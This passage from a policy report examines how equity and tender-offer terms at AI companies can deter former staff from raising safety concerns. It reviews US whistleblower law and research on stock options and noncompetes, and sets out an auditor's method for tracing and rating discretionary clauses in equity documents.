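An English judge could therefore ask a company what it considered before it left a critic out of a sale, and treat the lack of an answer as a defect. In Delaware, the critic must usually first show that the contract has a gap or a standard. Working in London does not guarantee that the English test applies, because a US company's equity documents usually choose US law, and even English courts treat some contractual rights as absolute.

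### When taking equity is unlawful retaliation

US federal law has no general ban on punishing people who raise safety concerns. Whether a critic is protected depends on what they reported, who they reported it to and what kind of company they worked for.

#### Securities whistleblowers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report possible securities violations to the SEC, and it covers private companies as well as listed ones. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the Act did not protect an employee who had complained only to senior management. The Act protects staff only if they report to the SEC in writing before the company retaliates.

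The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects employees who report fraud internally, but mainly at companies with publicly traded securities and those companies' contractors. When a company lists its shares, its staff therefore gain this protection as well as a market for their shares. Anthropic and SpaceX staff now have the protection, but OpenAI staff generally do not.

The act's standard of proof also favors employees. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court held that employees must prove that their report contributed to the employer's decision, but not that the employer intended to retaliate. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report.

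Neither act covers AI safety as such. An engineer who believes a safety test was a sham has a securities complaint only if the company may have misled investors about the test, for example by calling it rigorous while raising money. If the company told investors the truth about a dangerous model, her concern could fall outside both acts even if it were very serious.

Taking a concern to a journalist is riskier than taking it to a regulator. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled against two Boeing auditors who lost their jobs after speaking to a newspaper, because Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect leaks to the press.

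It is also unclear how far Dodd-Frank protects former employees. It forbids discrimination in the "terms and conditions of employment", which may not include a tender offer held two years after someone leaves. A former employee could argue that the equity was part of their pay. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether similar words in the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, cover retaliation after employment ends. One held in 2018 that they do not (*Potts*), and another held in 2021 that they do (*Felten*).

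| Law | Covers unlisted companies? | Covers former staff? | Covers a safety concern with no securities issue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank, on retaliation | Yes | Unsettled | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Generally not | Yes, under Labor Department rules | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17, on impeding reports | Yes | Yes | No |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes | Unclear | Yes, for certain staff and catastrophic risks |

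#### Agreements that impede reports

SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits any action to impede someone from telling the agency about a possible securities violation, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC doesn't need to show that a company punished anyone or even that anyone kept quiet. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR over the wording of a confidentiality statement, although it knew of no employee the statement had silenced.

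The rule also applies to private companies. In September 2023, Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company, agreed to pay $225,000 over its separation agreements. The agreements let departing employees report to the government but made them give up any whistleblower award. The SEC pays such awards out of the penalties it collects, so the waiver removed a financial reason to report.

In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements barred disparagement with no exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff waive whistleblower awards. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures. The SEC normally keeps its inquiries confidential, so silence from the agency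 would not mean that it had cleared the company.

If the allegations are accurate, the third term closely resembles Monolith's. OpenAI's terms may have been a stronger deterrent, because they put at risk both vested equity and an uncertain future award.

#### The proposed federal AI law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would fill much of the gap for safety concerns by protecting people who report a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Employees could report to regulators, Congress or managers, and could not sign away these rights in an employment contract.

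The bill went to a Senate committee and has no effect unless Congress passes it. If that does not happen before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. It would not protect statements to the press.

#### California

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has barred developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. The state's general whistleblower law covers employees who report suspected legal violations to the government or a supervisor. Neither law clearly protects an engineer who leaves the company and then gives an interview.

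### The critic left out of a tender

Suppose the engineer from the earlier examples has resigned, signed a release with no promise of silence, and given her interview. A few months later the company holds a tender offer at $210 a unit and does not invite her. She asks why and gets no reply. Like OpenAI's in 2023, her equity documents set no standard for choosing who may sell.

Her claim for breach of an express term would probably fail at once. She could rely on *Walker* if the tender clause contained a word like "reasonable", or on *Tatum* if it required good faith, but it does neither.

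The engineer might have a better claim if the company had promised to include former staff, as OpenAI did in June 2024. Laster used a doctrine called promissory estoppel to enforce one promise to Tatum that was not in his contract. The engineer would have to show that the company's promise covered her, and that she relied on it and was worse off as a result, perhaps by resigning when she did. A promise to include "eligible" former staff might not cover her.

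Her remaining argument is that the company breached the implied covenant, because nobody signing the agreement would have understood the power to choose sellers as a power to punish critics. The company would cite *Nemec* and respond that the contract let it choose sellers and that she could have foreseen being left out. The point is arguable, and *Desert Equities* gives her some support, but she must still show that the company excluded her because of the interview.

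That would be hard to prove. Her best evidence is timing, especially if the company invited her to the previous tender and her circumstances have not otherwise changed. She would also want to know whether the company left out other former staff who had said nothing. If it excluded everyone who had left within the past year, her case would be very weak. The company has the list of invitees, and she probably could not get it without a lawsuit.

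The emails about Walker came out only because his case went to trial, while Nemec's case ended before trial. The engineer would have to persuade a judge that her suspicion was plausible before she could see the company's internal messages.

Even then, the company could offer an ordinary explanation. In a case against the private-equity-backed company Sotera, a former employee named Roth claimed that its owners had timed share sales in bad faith to stop his equity from vesting. After trial, a Delaware court found that economic conditions and business decisions explained the timing. The engineer's former employer could say that it had limited funds, or that she might leak the tender documents. She would have to prove that the stated reason was not the true one.

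She would also have to prove a loss, although she still owns her units. If the tender let former staff sell up to $2 million each and the price has halved by the time of the trial, she has lost about $1 million. If the price has risen, she has gained from being excluded and may recover nothing.

The cost of suing could use up much of a $1 million award. Tatum's lawsuit took three years, with twenty depositions and a five-day trial, and his valuation experts alone billed about $489,000. In the US, each side normally pays its own lawyers.

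A retaliation claim would fail because she told a journalist and not the SEC. If she had first sent the SEC a written report that the company had misled investors about the test, Dodd-Frank might protect her. She would still need to show that the company knew about the report and excluded her from the tender because of it, and to persuade the court that the act covers excluding a former employee in this way.

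Rule 21F-17 wouldn't fill the gap. Only the SEC can enforce it, and the agency would need to show that some action impeded reports to it. An unexplained exclusion is weak evidence of that.

Her position would be much stronger if the company had put its threat in writing. OpenAI, for example, once told a departing employee that he could not take part in future tenders unless he signed its papers. A letter like that would be evidence of what the company wanted in return for access to the sale. If the papers also restricted reports to the SEC, the agency could act without proving that anyone had lost money.

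## Studies of whether unused powers keep people quiet

The most relevant evidence on whether unused powers keep people quiet comes from studies of stock options, unemployment benefits and noncompete clauses. Court cases and press reports don't show how many people stay quiet because of a power that is never used.

### Two reasons to stay quiet

Equity can discourage criticism in two ways. Criticism that lowers the company's value costs holders money. And if the company has discretion over their equity, they may fear that it will punish them by taking or freezing what they hold. The first applies even without that discretion, so someone with ordinary listed shares that the company can't touch still has a financial reason to keep quiet about a fraud.

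The engineer from the earlier examples has 20,000 units worth $4.2 million. Suppose her interview would lower the company's value by 1%, costing her $42,000, and create a 5% chance that the company cancels all her units, an expected loss of $210,000. If she held twice as many units, both losses would double. So if a study finds that people with more equity criticize the company less, that doesn't show whether they are worried about lowering the company's value or about being punished.

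Anonymous reports are more helpful for separating the two. An anonymous tip can lower a company's value as much as a signed one, but the company can't punish the sender without knowing who it is.

### Stock options at companies that misreported

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines stock options granted to ordinary staff at companies accused of misreporting their finances. Its sample covers 784 shareholder class actions against 663 companies from 1996 to 2011. According to Posner (2016), who summarized the study for a law firm, companies where an employee blew the whistle had granted ordinary staff options over an average of 1.37% of their shares during the misreporting, compared with 2.44% at companies where nobody did.

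Rajgopal concluded from this that even a small increase in stock-based incentives can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing (Athens CEO, *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers*, 2016).

The data support a weaker conclusion, because nobody assigned the options at random. Companies that grant a lot of options may differ from others in their culture, or in how many employees could have spotted the fraud. The misreporting companies granted options over 2.17% of their shares before they began to misreport and 2.49% while they were misreporting, compared with 1.62% at the control companies. Nearly two-thirds of the gap during the misreporting therefore existed before it began.

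Call and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence is circumstantial because they couldn't observe why anyone stayed silent. Sloan (2016) agreed in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* and found the results "puzzling in several respects". Granting options to thousands of employees does seem a wasteful way to silence the few who know about a fraud.

The study could also understate the effect. If options kept everyone at a company quiet and the fraud never came out, there was probably no lawsuit, so the company isn't in the sample.

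The study mainly concerns employees' wish for a higher share price, because exposing a fraud lowers the price. Fear of being fired may also have kept employees quiet, since they would usually lose their unvested options. But the researchers could not examine vesting periods, so they could not separate options that employees might lose from those they had already earned.

Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, provide some support for the price explanation. They found that companies managed their earnings more when ordinary staff received more options, especially when those options gave staff stronger performance incentives. However, this evidence concerns what staff do to raise reported profits, not what they keep to themselves.

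### Experiments with option holders

In their draft paper *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson tested the idea on 211 people who had received stock options, most of them managers or executives. Each read about a department manager whose yearly pay is about 80% options and who discovers that a superior is disguising expenses as assets. Participants rated how likely they were to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

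The option holders averaged 5.69 and a control group of 216 salaried employees averaged 5.85. The difference is not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. The reported figures are compatible with anything from a slight increase in reporting to a drop of nearly half a point.

The control group was also a poor comparison, because 57% of its members had held stock options at some time. Since the hotline was anonymous, the experiment provides little evidence about people who fear being identified. Its chief weakness is that participants risked nothing by saying they would report a fictional manager.

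Among the option holders, willingness to report was highest, at 6.04, when the options were valuable and some would vest the next day. A simple theory of hush money predicts the opposite. The chance to sell before the news broke is a possible but doubtful explanation, because the people who intended to sell were not especially likely to report. About 65% of those with options about to vest said they would sell after discovering the fraud, which would generally be illegal insider trading.

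Staff at a private company usually can't sell their shares before reporting a concern, so their position is closer to that of people with restricted stock. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) compared restricted stock with stock that managers could sell freely. Restricted stock made managers more likely to report if a large reward was available, but could undermine reporting if it wasn't. The second result is the relevant one for an AI researcher whose safety concern involves no securities violation, because that researcher can't expect an SEC award. As in the study by Scheetz and colleagues, the managers were making choices in an experiment and weren't risking their own careers.

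### When losing a job costs less

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) came closer to isolating the effect of fear. They studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which make dismissal less costly but give workers no stake in their employer's value. After benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also rose, so the extra complaints were not all frivolous.

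The effects were concentrated at companies where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations, which is consistent with fear having kept people quiet. The main weakness is that benefits may rise when other things that affect complaints are also changing, such as unemployment or a state's politics. The pattern across companies makes it less likely that those changes explain the whole result, but does not rule it out.

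*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) examines a legal protection rather than a financial one. Workplace injuries fell substantially after US states barred employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for injuries. The study measured injuries, not reports, so workers may have spoken up more, or employers may have fixed hazards because they expected workers to speak up.

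Both studies concern dismissal, a punishment that employers use often. They are good evidence that people speak up more when retaliation would harm them less, but they don't test the effect of a power that a company has never used.

The evidence is mixed on whether a reward for speaking up can cancel out the fear of doing so. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that whistleblowers filed more lawsuits under the False Claims Act after appeals courts made suing more lucrative. But in *Whistleblowing on Fraud for Pay*, a study of what adults said they would do, money did not significantly increase people's trust in the organization when the threat of retaliation was high. The lawsuits are better evidence because people actually filed them, although they can't show how many others stayed silent despite the reward.

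### Noncompetes that no court would enforce

Noncompete clauses allow a more direct test of unused powers. Some US states refuse to enforce them, so a worker there could generally ignore the clause and win in court. If the clause still changes what workers there do, the cause is something other than the law.

*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) surveyed about 11,500 US workers. Those with noncompetes were less likely to change jobs, and more likely to avoid competitors when they did, whether or not their state enforces the clauses. An earlier draft, *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (2018), reports that the clause was a factor in workers' decisions to reject about 40% of the offers they received from competitors. Workers who expected their employer to sue and a court to enforce the clause were nearly 60 percentage points more likely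 to turn down an offer because of it.

Reminders seemed to matter even more than these beliefs. People who got a reminder from their employer were 39 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer, and once the researchers accounted for reminders, the link between beliefs and turning down offers became much weaker.

The survey is limited because companies choose which workers to bind with noncompetes and which to remind. An employer may choose to remind the people it most wants to keep, and those people may have other reasons to stay. The effect is also not universal, since 67% of people who had ever signed a noncompete said it had never affected a decision to move.

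Many workers don't know whether noncompetes are enforceable in their state. About 70% of employees in states that don't enforce these clauses believed they were enforceable there, compared with about 75% in states that do, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent research. *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr, 2024), the study under review, concludes that these mistakes probably lead employees to pass up better jobs.

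### A clause that the company had agreed never to enforce

The best evidence on unused powers is an experiment from 2023 that avoids the main problem with the surveys. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) worked with two investment firms to offer short recruiting jobs to almost 14,000 freelance recruiters. The researchers randomly gave each contract a noncompete on the first page, a noncompete on page seven, or none. The noncompete lasted six months and covered the whole United States. The firm had agreed never to enforce it, but it looked real to the recruiters.

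About four weeks after finishing the job, recruiters received an offer from a competing firm. At first, those with noncompetes were no less likely to accept. Then the first firm sent all of them a routine reminder of their obligations. After that, recruiters offered the page-one noncompete were 36% less likely to work for the competitor than those offered none, and those offered the page-seven noncompete were 52% less likely.

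These percentages include people who never took the first job. Of the recruiters who took it without a noncompete, 39% worked for the competitor after the reminder. Signing the page-one version reduced that share by about 12 percentage points, and signing the page-seven version reduced it by about 20.

Everyone got a reminder, including people whose contracts had only confidentiality terms, so the reminder alone can't explain the difference. The law can't explain it either, because the effect was about the same in states that don't enforce noncompetes.

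The page-seven noncompete had no effect until someone mentioned it, largely because people hadn't read it. Half of the recruiters who opened that contract spent 2.6 seconds or less on the page. The page-one noncompete also had no effect until the reminder, which is more surprising because those recruiters had signed separately to acknowledge it. Experts who forecast the results had expected it to deter people even before the reminder. The recruiters may have assumed that the firm wouldn't bother to enforce it, until a message made them think somebody was paying attention.

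The experiment also gives some idea of what happens when people learn that a restriction has gone. The firm released some recruiters early, again chosen at random, and they were 20% more likely to apply for a competitor's vacancy than those still waiting to be released.

The experiment's main weakness for this report is that little was at stake. The recruiters had done a task that paid for at most one hour, at $25 or $60, and they were deciding whether to take more work, not whether to accuse anyone. The experiment is still strong evidence that a company can change people's behavior with a clause it never enforces, and that a clause nobody has noticed has very little effect.

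This result suggests that equity terms keep people quiet mainly when something reminds them of the terms. A cancellation clause deep in an LLC agreement probably silences few people while it goes unread. OpenAI's separation letters told people that they had to sign to keep their vested units, which was a much more direct reminder than the one in the experiment. Tender offers may also work as reminders, since each one shows staff that the company decides who can sell.

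### From these studies to equity in AI companies

The percentages above aren't forecasts for AI companies. A 52% drop in recruiters taking short jobs, for example, doesn't mean that half of all critics at an AI company stay silent. But it is fairly clear whether some of the differences between the settings would strengthen or weaken the effect at AI companies.

To enforce a noncompete, a company has to pay for a lawsuit and persuade a judge, but it can exclude someone from a tender offer just by leaving their name off a list. Many workers who obey an unenforceable noncompete are mistaken about the law, and better information could free them. An equity holder who fears exclusion may be right that the company can do it, given how Delaware courts have treated broad discretion, so that fear should be harder to dispel.

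The holdings are also far larger than the sums in these studies. Unemployment benefits usually come to a few hundred dollars a week, and an increase in them was enough to change how many people complained. A threat to $4.2 million could plausibly have a much larger effect, though not necessarily in proportion, because wealth also makes people independent. An early OpenAI employee who sold $30 million of stock in October 2025 can afford to lose the rest more easily than a colleague who joined later and has never been able to sell. If fear of loss keeps people quiet, the colleague would probably be more cautious.

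Employees' wish for a higher share price probably does less to keep them quiet about safety concerns than it did in the study of misreporting. Exposing an accounting fraud lowers a company's valuation almost by definition, because some of the reported profits never existed. A report that a company skipped a safety test may not affect its valuation at all. Staff who believe that an accident would ruin the company might even report a safety problem, at least internally, to protect their equity.

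The hardest difference to judge is the motive for speaking. A critic usually gains nothing by it, unlike a recruiter who gets paid for ignoring a noncompete, so a small risk might be enough to keep the critic quiet. But someone who thinks a product could kill people may not weigh the money in the same way.

### A study of tender discretion

In June 2024, OpenAI promised former staff the same sales limit as current staff. Comparing public criticism by former staff before and after the promise would not isolate its effect. OpenAI had released most of them from their non-disparagement agreements only weeks earlier, and the press was covering both changes, so any increase in criticism could have come from the release or the publicity.

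A survey experiment would be a cheap first study. Researchers would recruit people who hold equity in private AI companies and ask them to imagine finding that a safety test was a sham. In the scenario, every participant would have the same vested holding, with a tender offer due in six months, but two other facts would vary at random.

| | Criticism would cut the company's value by 10% | Criticism would not affect its value |
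|---|---|---|
| **The company chooses who may sell** | Price and fear both discourage criticism | Only fear does |
| **A fixed rule decides who may sell** | Only price does | Neither does |

Participants would say whether they would raise the problem with a manager, a regulator or a journalist, and whether they would give their name. Differences between the rows would show the effect of discretion over the tender, and differences between the columns would show the effect of the price. The survey should ask about anonymous reports separately, because discretion should matter much less for those. It would still measure only what people say they would do, and most people like to think they would speak up.

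A field trial at several companies would measure what employees actually do. Before its next tender, each company would choose half its teams at random and give their members a binding promise that a published rule, such as two years of service, would decide who could sell. An outside administrator would apply the rule. For the other teams, the company would still choose who could sell, as usual. Everyone would hold the same stock at the same price, so both groups would have the same reason to want a higher price.

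Each group would need an equally prominent notice of its terms, since the recruiting experiment suggests that an unread promise would have no effect. But a notice that the company may exclude people could itself frighten them. Adding a third group that receives no notice would let researchers measure this effect. The notices should also tell staff about their legal right to report violations, and every team should get the promise once the trial ends.

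Independent researchers would then count the concerns that staff raised over the following year and keep the names from the company. They would need to count signed and anonymous reports separately. If signed reports rose and anonymous ones fell by the same amount, the promise would have led staff to sign more of their reports without increasing the number of concerns they raised.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose 10% of staff raise a concern each year under the usual terms and 15% would do so with the promise. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the standard 5% significance level, researchers would need about 680 people in each of the two main groups. Assigning whole teams instead of individuals might raise that number to about 1,000, because colleagues influence one another.

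Public criticism is much rarer than internal reports. If the promise raised it from 1% of staff to 1.5%, a trial would need about 7,700 people in each group by the same calculation, before any allowance for teams. That is almost three times Anthropic's reported workforce in total, so a trial at one company of Anthropic's size could measure the effect on internal reports but probably not on public criticism.

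## How an auditor traces equity powers outside the employment contract

An auditor looking for equity levers should start with the equity a person holds, because the employment file may not mention the levers. In 2023, OpenAI's staff worked for OpenAI OpCo, LLC or its affiliates, but their units were in a different company, Aestas, and they sold them through a third, Aestas Management Company. An auditor who asked only the employer for its contracts could have missed all four levers.

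### From the holding to the last document

The auditor can trace the documents in five steps:

1. List every grant the person has received, with its date, type, number of units and issuer. The issuer's ownership ledger is a useful check, because an online account may no longer show canceled units.
2. Open the award agreement for each grant. Two grants to the same person may have different terms.
3. Write down every document that the award agreement incorporates or mentions. Do the same for each of those documents, until no new ones appear.
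4. Record each document's date, parties and governing law, who can amend it, whether the holder must consent, and which document prevails in a conflict.
5. Mark every document that the company has not supplied.

A single option grant on SpaceX's December 2024 forms shows how far this can lead.

| Document | What leads the auditor to it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant notice and option agreement | The grant itself | SpaceX, with the holder's written consent if the change hurts them |
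| 2024 equity plan | The option agreement incorporates it | The board, with the holder's consent if the change impairs an existing award |
| Board rules and interpretations | The option is subject to them, including future ones | The board |
| Company policies | A material violation can be Cause | Presumably SpaceX alone |
| Bylaws | They contain further transfer restrictions and some exceptions | Not stated in these papers |
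| Confidentiality and employment agreements | The grant notice keeps both in force, and either may define Cause | Not stated in these papers |
| Arbitration agreement | The plan sends disputes to arbitration under it | Not stated in these papers |
| Voting proxy | The holder may have to sign one to exercise the option | SpaceX provides the form |

The public exhibit contains only the documents in the first two rows. Of the rest, the board's rules and the company's policies deserve the most attention, because SpaceX can probably change them without amending the grant.

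Under the plan, a document on the company's intranet counts as "written", so the auditor should save dated copies and ask whether people who leave can still read the terms that bind them. Texas law governs the plan, so the Delaware rulings on equity might persuade a judge or arbitrator but would not be binding.

Older grants, such as those under SpaceX's 2012 and 2015 plans, need their own trace, and an auditor who reviews only the newest equity plan can easily overlook them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar error in audits of AI systems, "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines the company's best-behaved system, finds it safe, and overlooks a riskier one.

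### Records that show how the powers work

The contracts show what a company may do, but the auditor needs five other kinds of record to learn who can do it and on what terms.

**Tender papers** give the conditions of a particular sale. The Aestas agreement let the manager choose the sellers but listed no criteria. An internal document obtained by CNBC, "Overview and Recap of OpenAI's Tender Process", gave the separate sales limits for current and former staff. An auditor with only the contract would have found the power to set such limits, but not the limits themselves. The auditor's request should cover the invitations and explanations sent to each group of holders, since these may differ.

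**Board and committee resolutions** show who made a decision, when, and sometimes why. They can also change what a person owns. Under section 8(b) of SpaceX's plan, the board's records prevail if the award agreement contradicts them because of a clerical error. An employee whose agreement lists 10,000 options might therefore be entitled to only 1,000, and only the resolution would reveal the mistake.

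**Delegations of authority** show who can act without the full board. SpaceX's board may give its powers under the plan to a committee, which may pass them to a subcommittee. The board may also let officers grant awards and set their terms, but it may not let them determine fair market value. An auditor needs the delegations to know whether "the Board" in a clause means eight directors or two.

**Valuation reports** show the basis for the repurchase price. In the earlier example, the company repurchased units at $63, 70% below the tender price of $210. The contract might call both prices "fair market value", but the valuation report would show how much of the gap came from an old valuation date, a discount for restricted shares or some other assumption.

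**Eligibility rules in the equity software** determine who sees an offer. A tender's written terms might include all former staff, while a filter hides the offer from anyone a manager has marked ineligible. The auditor should ask for the rules, the data fields they use, the names of people who can override them and the log of past changes. The software may also hold the best evidence of what each holder agreed to. SpaceX's staff, for example, accept their awards online in a service called Shareworks.

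### A grid for rating clauses

The auditor can then rate each clause on eight features.

| Feature | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An event that outsiders can confirm, such as a conviction | A defined event that the company must judge, such as a material breach | A vague ground, or none |
| Decision-maker | Someone independent of the company | The board | An executive, or an entity that executives control |
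| Standard | An objective test | Good faith | Sole discretion, or no stated standard |
| Price | A recent market price or independent appraisal | Fair market value, as the board determines it | $0, or whatever the company chooses |
| Notice | Reasons, and time to respond | Notice without reasons | None |
| Time limit | A short period after a fixed event | A long period, or one the company can extend | None |
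| Review | A court or arbitrator can reconsider the facts | A court or arbitrator can consider only good faith | None |
| Power to amend | Only with the holder's consent | The company, unless the change harms the holder | The company alone |

If the relevant document is missing, the rating is "unknown". An auditor who enters "low" instead rewards the company for withholding documents.

The next table applies the grid to three clauses from the Aestas agreement and one from SpaceX's plan.

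| Feature | Aestas 7.5(d): cancellation | Aestas 7.8(g): redemption | Aestas 7.9: tender offers | SpaceX 2(e): final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High: includes "materially adverse" membership | High: any assignee, at any time | High: no ground needed to leave someone out | High: any board decision under the plan |
| Decision-maker | High: Aestas, which OpenAI controlled | High: Aestas | High: its manager, an OpenAI entity | Medium: the board, or a committee with its powers |
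| Standard | High: sole discretion, once a ground for removal exists | High: sole discretion | High: none stated | Medium: good faith |
| Price | High: $0, and the holder may have to repay past payouts | Unknown: fair market value, without a public definition | High: the manager sets it | Does not apply directly |
| Notice | High: none in the clause | High: none in the clause | High: none in the clause | High: none in the clause |
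| Time limit | High: none, and the company can backdate | High: none | High: none | High: none |
| Review | Unknown | Unknown: an accountant may check payouts but not the price | Unknown | Medium: good faith only |
| Power to amend | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Medium: the board, with consent if the change impairs an award |

Adding up the ratings would hide how easily the company can use each power. To cancel units under 7.5(d), Aestas first had to remove the holder on one of three grounds. To redeem the engineer's 20,000 units under 7.8(g) at $210 each, it would have needed $4.2 million in cash. It could leave her out of a tender under 7.9 without making any finding or spending any money. A cautious company is therefore most likely to use exclusion, even though cancellation does the most damage.

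SpaceX's section 2(e) makes other clauses harder to challenge but takes nothing from anyone itself, so the auditor should apply its "medium" rating for review to every clause that relies on a board decision. The auditor should also check who makes each decision, because section 2(e) protects decisions that "the Board" makes in good faith, while the definition of Cause leaves that decision to "the Company". If a human resources manager decides that a dismissal was for Cause, section 2(e) does not clearly protect the decision. SpaceX could answer that the board has power to settle disputes about the plan and could adopt the manager's finding as its own. The delegations and resolutions would show whether the board had done so.

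### When two moderate clauses make a severe one

An auditor who rates clauses one at a time can miss a power that arises only from their combination. The exit papers that CNBC saw required sellers to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". A company can reasonably refuse to deal with people who break its policies, and companies commonly and reasonably reserve the right to revise them. But a company with both powers could ban public comments about safety tests in March, then exclude someone from a June tender for discussing the tests in an April interview, without any equity document mentioning speech.

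Two sections of SpaceX's plan combine in a less obvious way. Section 14(n) lets the board or the chief executive decide, in their sole discretion, whether an approved leave of absence interrupts a person's "Continuous Service", including sick leave as far as the law permits. Companies need some rule like this, because a year's leave might otherwise count toward vesting. But under section 5(g), the 60-day period for exercising vested options starts when Continuous Service ends, so a decision about leave could also affect when that period starts.

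Suppose an engineer on sick leave criticizes the company. She has the options from the earlier example, which would cost $200,000 to exercise and bring a gain of $800,000. If the chief executive decides that her leave interrupted her service, the company could claim that her 60 days to exercise them have begun. She would then have to pay $200,000, plus any tax, or lose the options, even though nobody has dismissed her.

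She could argue that section 5(g) applies only when service "terminates", not when it is interrupted. SpaceX could reply that the plan defines service as continuous only if it "is not interrupted or terminated". Her reading seems better, since the drafters used both words in the definition but only one in section 5(g). Laws on medical leave might also protect her. But an auditor should record the combination even if it would probably fail in arbitration, because the holder would have to decide within 60 days whether to risk $800,000 on winning.

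To find such combinations, the auditor can note the status a holder must have before each clause applies and the status they have afterwards. Section 14(n) can leave someone without Continuous Service, and section 5(g) applies to people without it, so section 14(n) can make section 5(g) apply. Thirty clauses form 870 ordered pairs (30 × 29), too many to examine closely. Working backwards from the four levers is quicker. The auditor asks what must be true before the company can cancel, repurchase, exclude or offer worse terms, and which other clauses could make it true.

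### Words to search for, and what a search misses

A keyword search helps an auditor decide what to read first. The following phrases come from the OpenAI and SpaceX documents:

- **Free choice:** "sole and absolute discretion", "sole determination", "as determined by the Company", "considered by the Company"
- **Unequal treatment:** "need not be identical", "need not take the same action", "may be eligible"
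- **Rules kept elsewhere:** "applicable company policies", "rules and regulations", "from time to time"
- **Open-ended demands:** "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", "any other documents"
- **Protection from challenge:** "final, binding and conclusive", "will not be deemed to have been impaired"

Many search hits will be harmless. For example, SpaceX's plan uses "sole discretion" for matters such as how people pay the exercise price and how the company withholds tax.

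Missed clauses are a more serious problem. A search for "discretion" would not find Aestas section 7.9, which contains only the words "The Manager shall determine". It would also miss SpaceX's right to take back shares for $0 after a dismissal for Cause, because that clause just states the price. The power over sick leave is in a list of definitions, which a hurried reader may skip.

Poor scans can also make a text search miss a clause. In one machine-readable copy of the leaked Aestas pages, the "zero" in section 7.5(d)'s cancellation clause appears as "ze10", so a search for "cancelled and reduced to zero" finds the cancellation rule in 7.5(c) but not the harsher one in 7.5(d). A search with the American spelling "canceled" finds neither.

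A search cannot find a protection that the drafters left out, such as a notice period or a right to reply, so somebody has to read the clauses against the grid. A language model can speed this up and will recognize unusual wording that a keyword search would miss, but neither method can detect a power in a document that the auditor never received.

### Getting the documents

#### Legal privilege

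In the US, attorney-client privilege generally protects confidential communications in which a company seeks or receives legal advice. It does not make an operating agreement or a tender notice secret just because a lawyer wrote it. A lawyer's memo on whether the company may exclude a particular critic would usually be privileged. The company has a legitimate reason not to show that memo to an outside auditor, because it could then lose the right to withhold the memo in a later lawsuit.

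The auditor can often avoid the problem by asking for facts instead of advice, such as the final resolution, who voted, the date and the criteria they applied. If the company withholds any documents, it should list each one's date, author, recipients and general subject. This list can be useful even without the documents. For example, it might show 14 legal memos about tender eligibility in the month after a critical interview.

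A company may also propose to hire the auditor through its lawyers, hoping that privilege will cover the audit itself. This can make managers more candid, but it may let the company suppress the findings. An auditor who agrees should first get a written right to publish the ratings.

#### Affiliates and outside administrators

A company can honestly answer a request for "all our equity documents" and still leave out most of them if another entity holds them. For OpenAI in 2023, an auditor would have needed to name at least Aestas, Aestas Management Company and their manager in the request. The Aestas agreement repeatedly refers to the management company's agreement, so the auditor could not have finished the trace without both contracts.

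Law firms, valuation firms and software providers hold other records, and they normally take instructions from the company, not the auditor. The audit contract should therefore require the company to instruct them in writing to cooperate. Direct access to their records also lets the auditor check what management supplies. For example, a difference between the software provider's list of eligible sellers and management's list would indicate an error or an attempt to mislead the auditor.

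#### Copies from former staff

Former staff can supply the letters they received, which may differ from the templates in the company's files. The public knows about OpenAI's threat to exclude people from tender offers because reporters saw documents like these. A former employee's copy also shows what a document said on a particular date, which helps if the company later replaces it on its intranet.

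The auditor can use these copies to test whether the company has handed over everything. Suppose former staff supply 20 exit letters, and 18 match templates the company has produced. The other two are strong evidence that its files are incomplete. If all 20 match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of exit letters used a missing template, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. This assumes that the 20 letters are a random sample, which they rarely will be, since people with unusual or harsh terms may be especially keen or especially afraid to share them.

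That fear can be reasonable, because a confidentiality agreement may cover the papers, and under terms like SpaceX's an unauthorized disclosure can count as Cause. Before asking for copies, the auditor should get the company's written promise not to penalize anyone for supplying them. The auditor should keep the suppliers' names from the company and remove grant numbers and signing dates that could identify them. Leaked copies are often incomplete, which is why several of the Aestas ratings above are "unknown".

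#### What the auditor may publish

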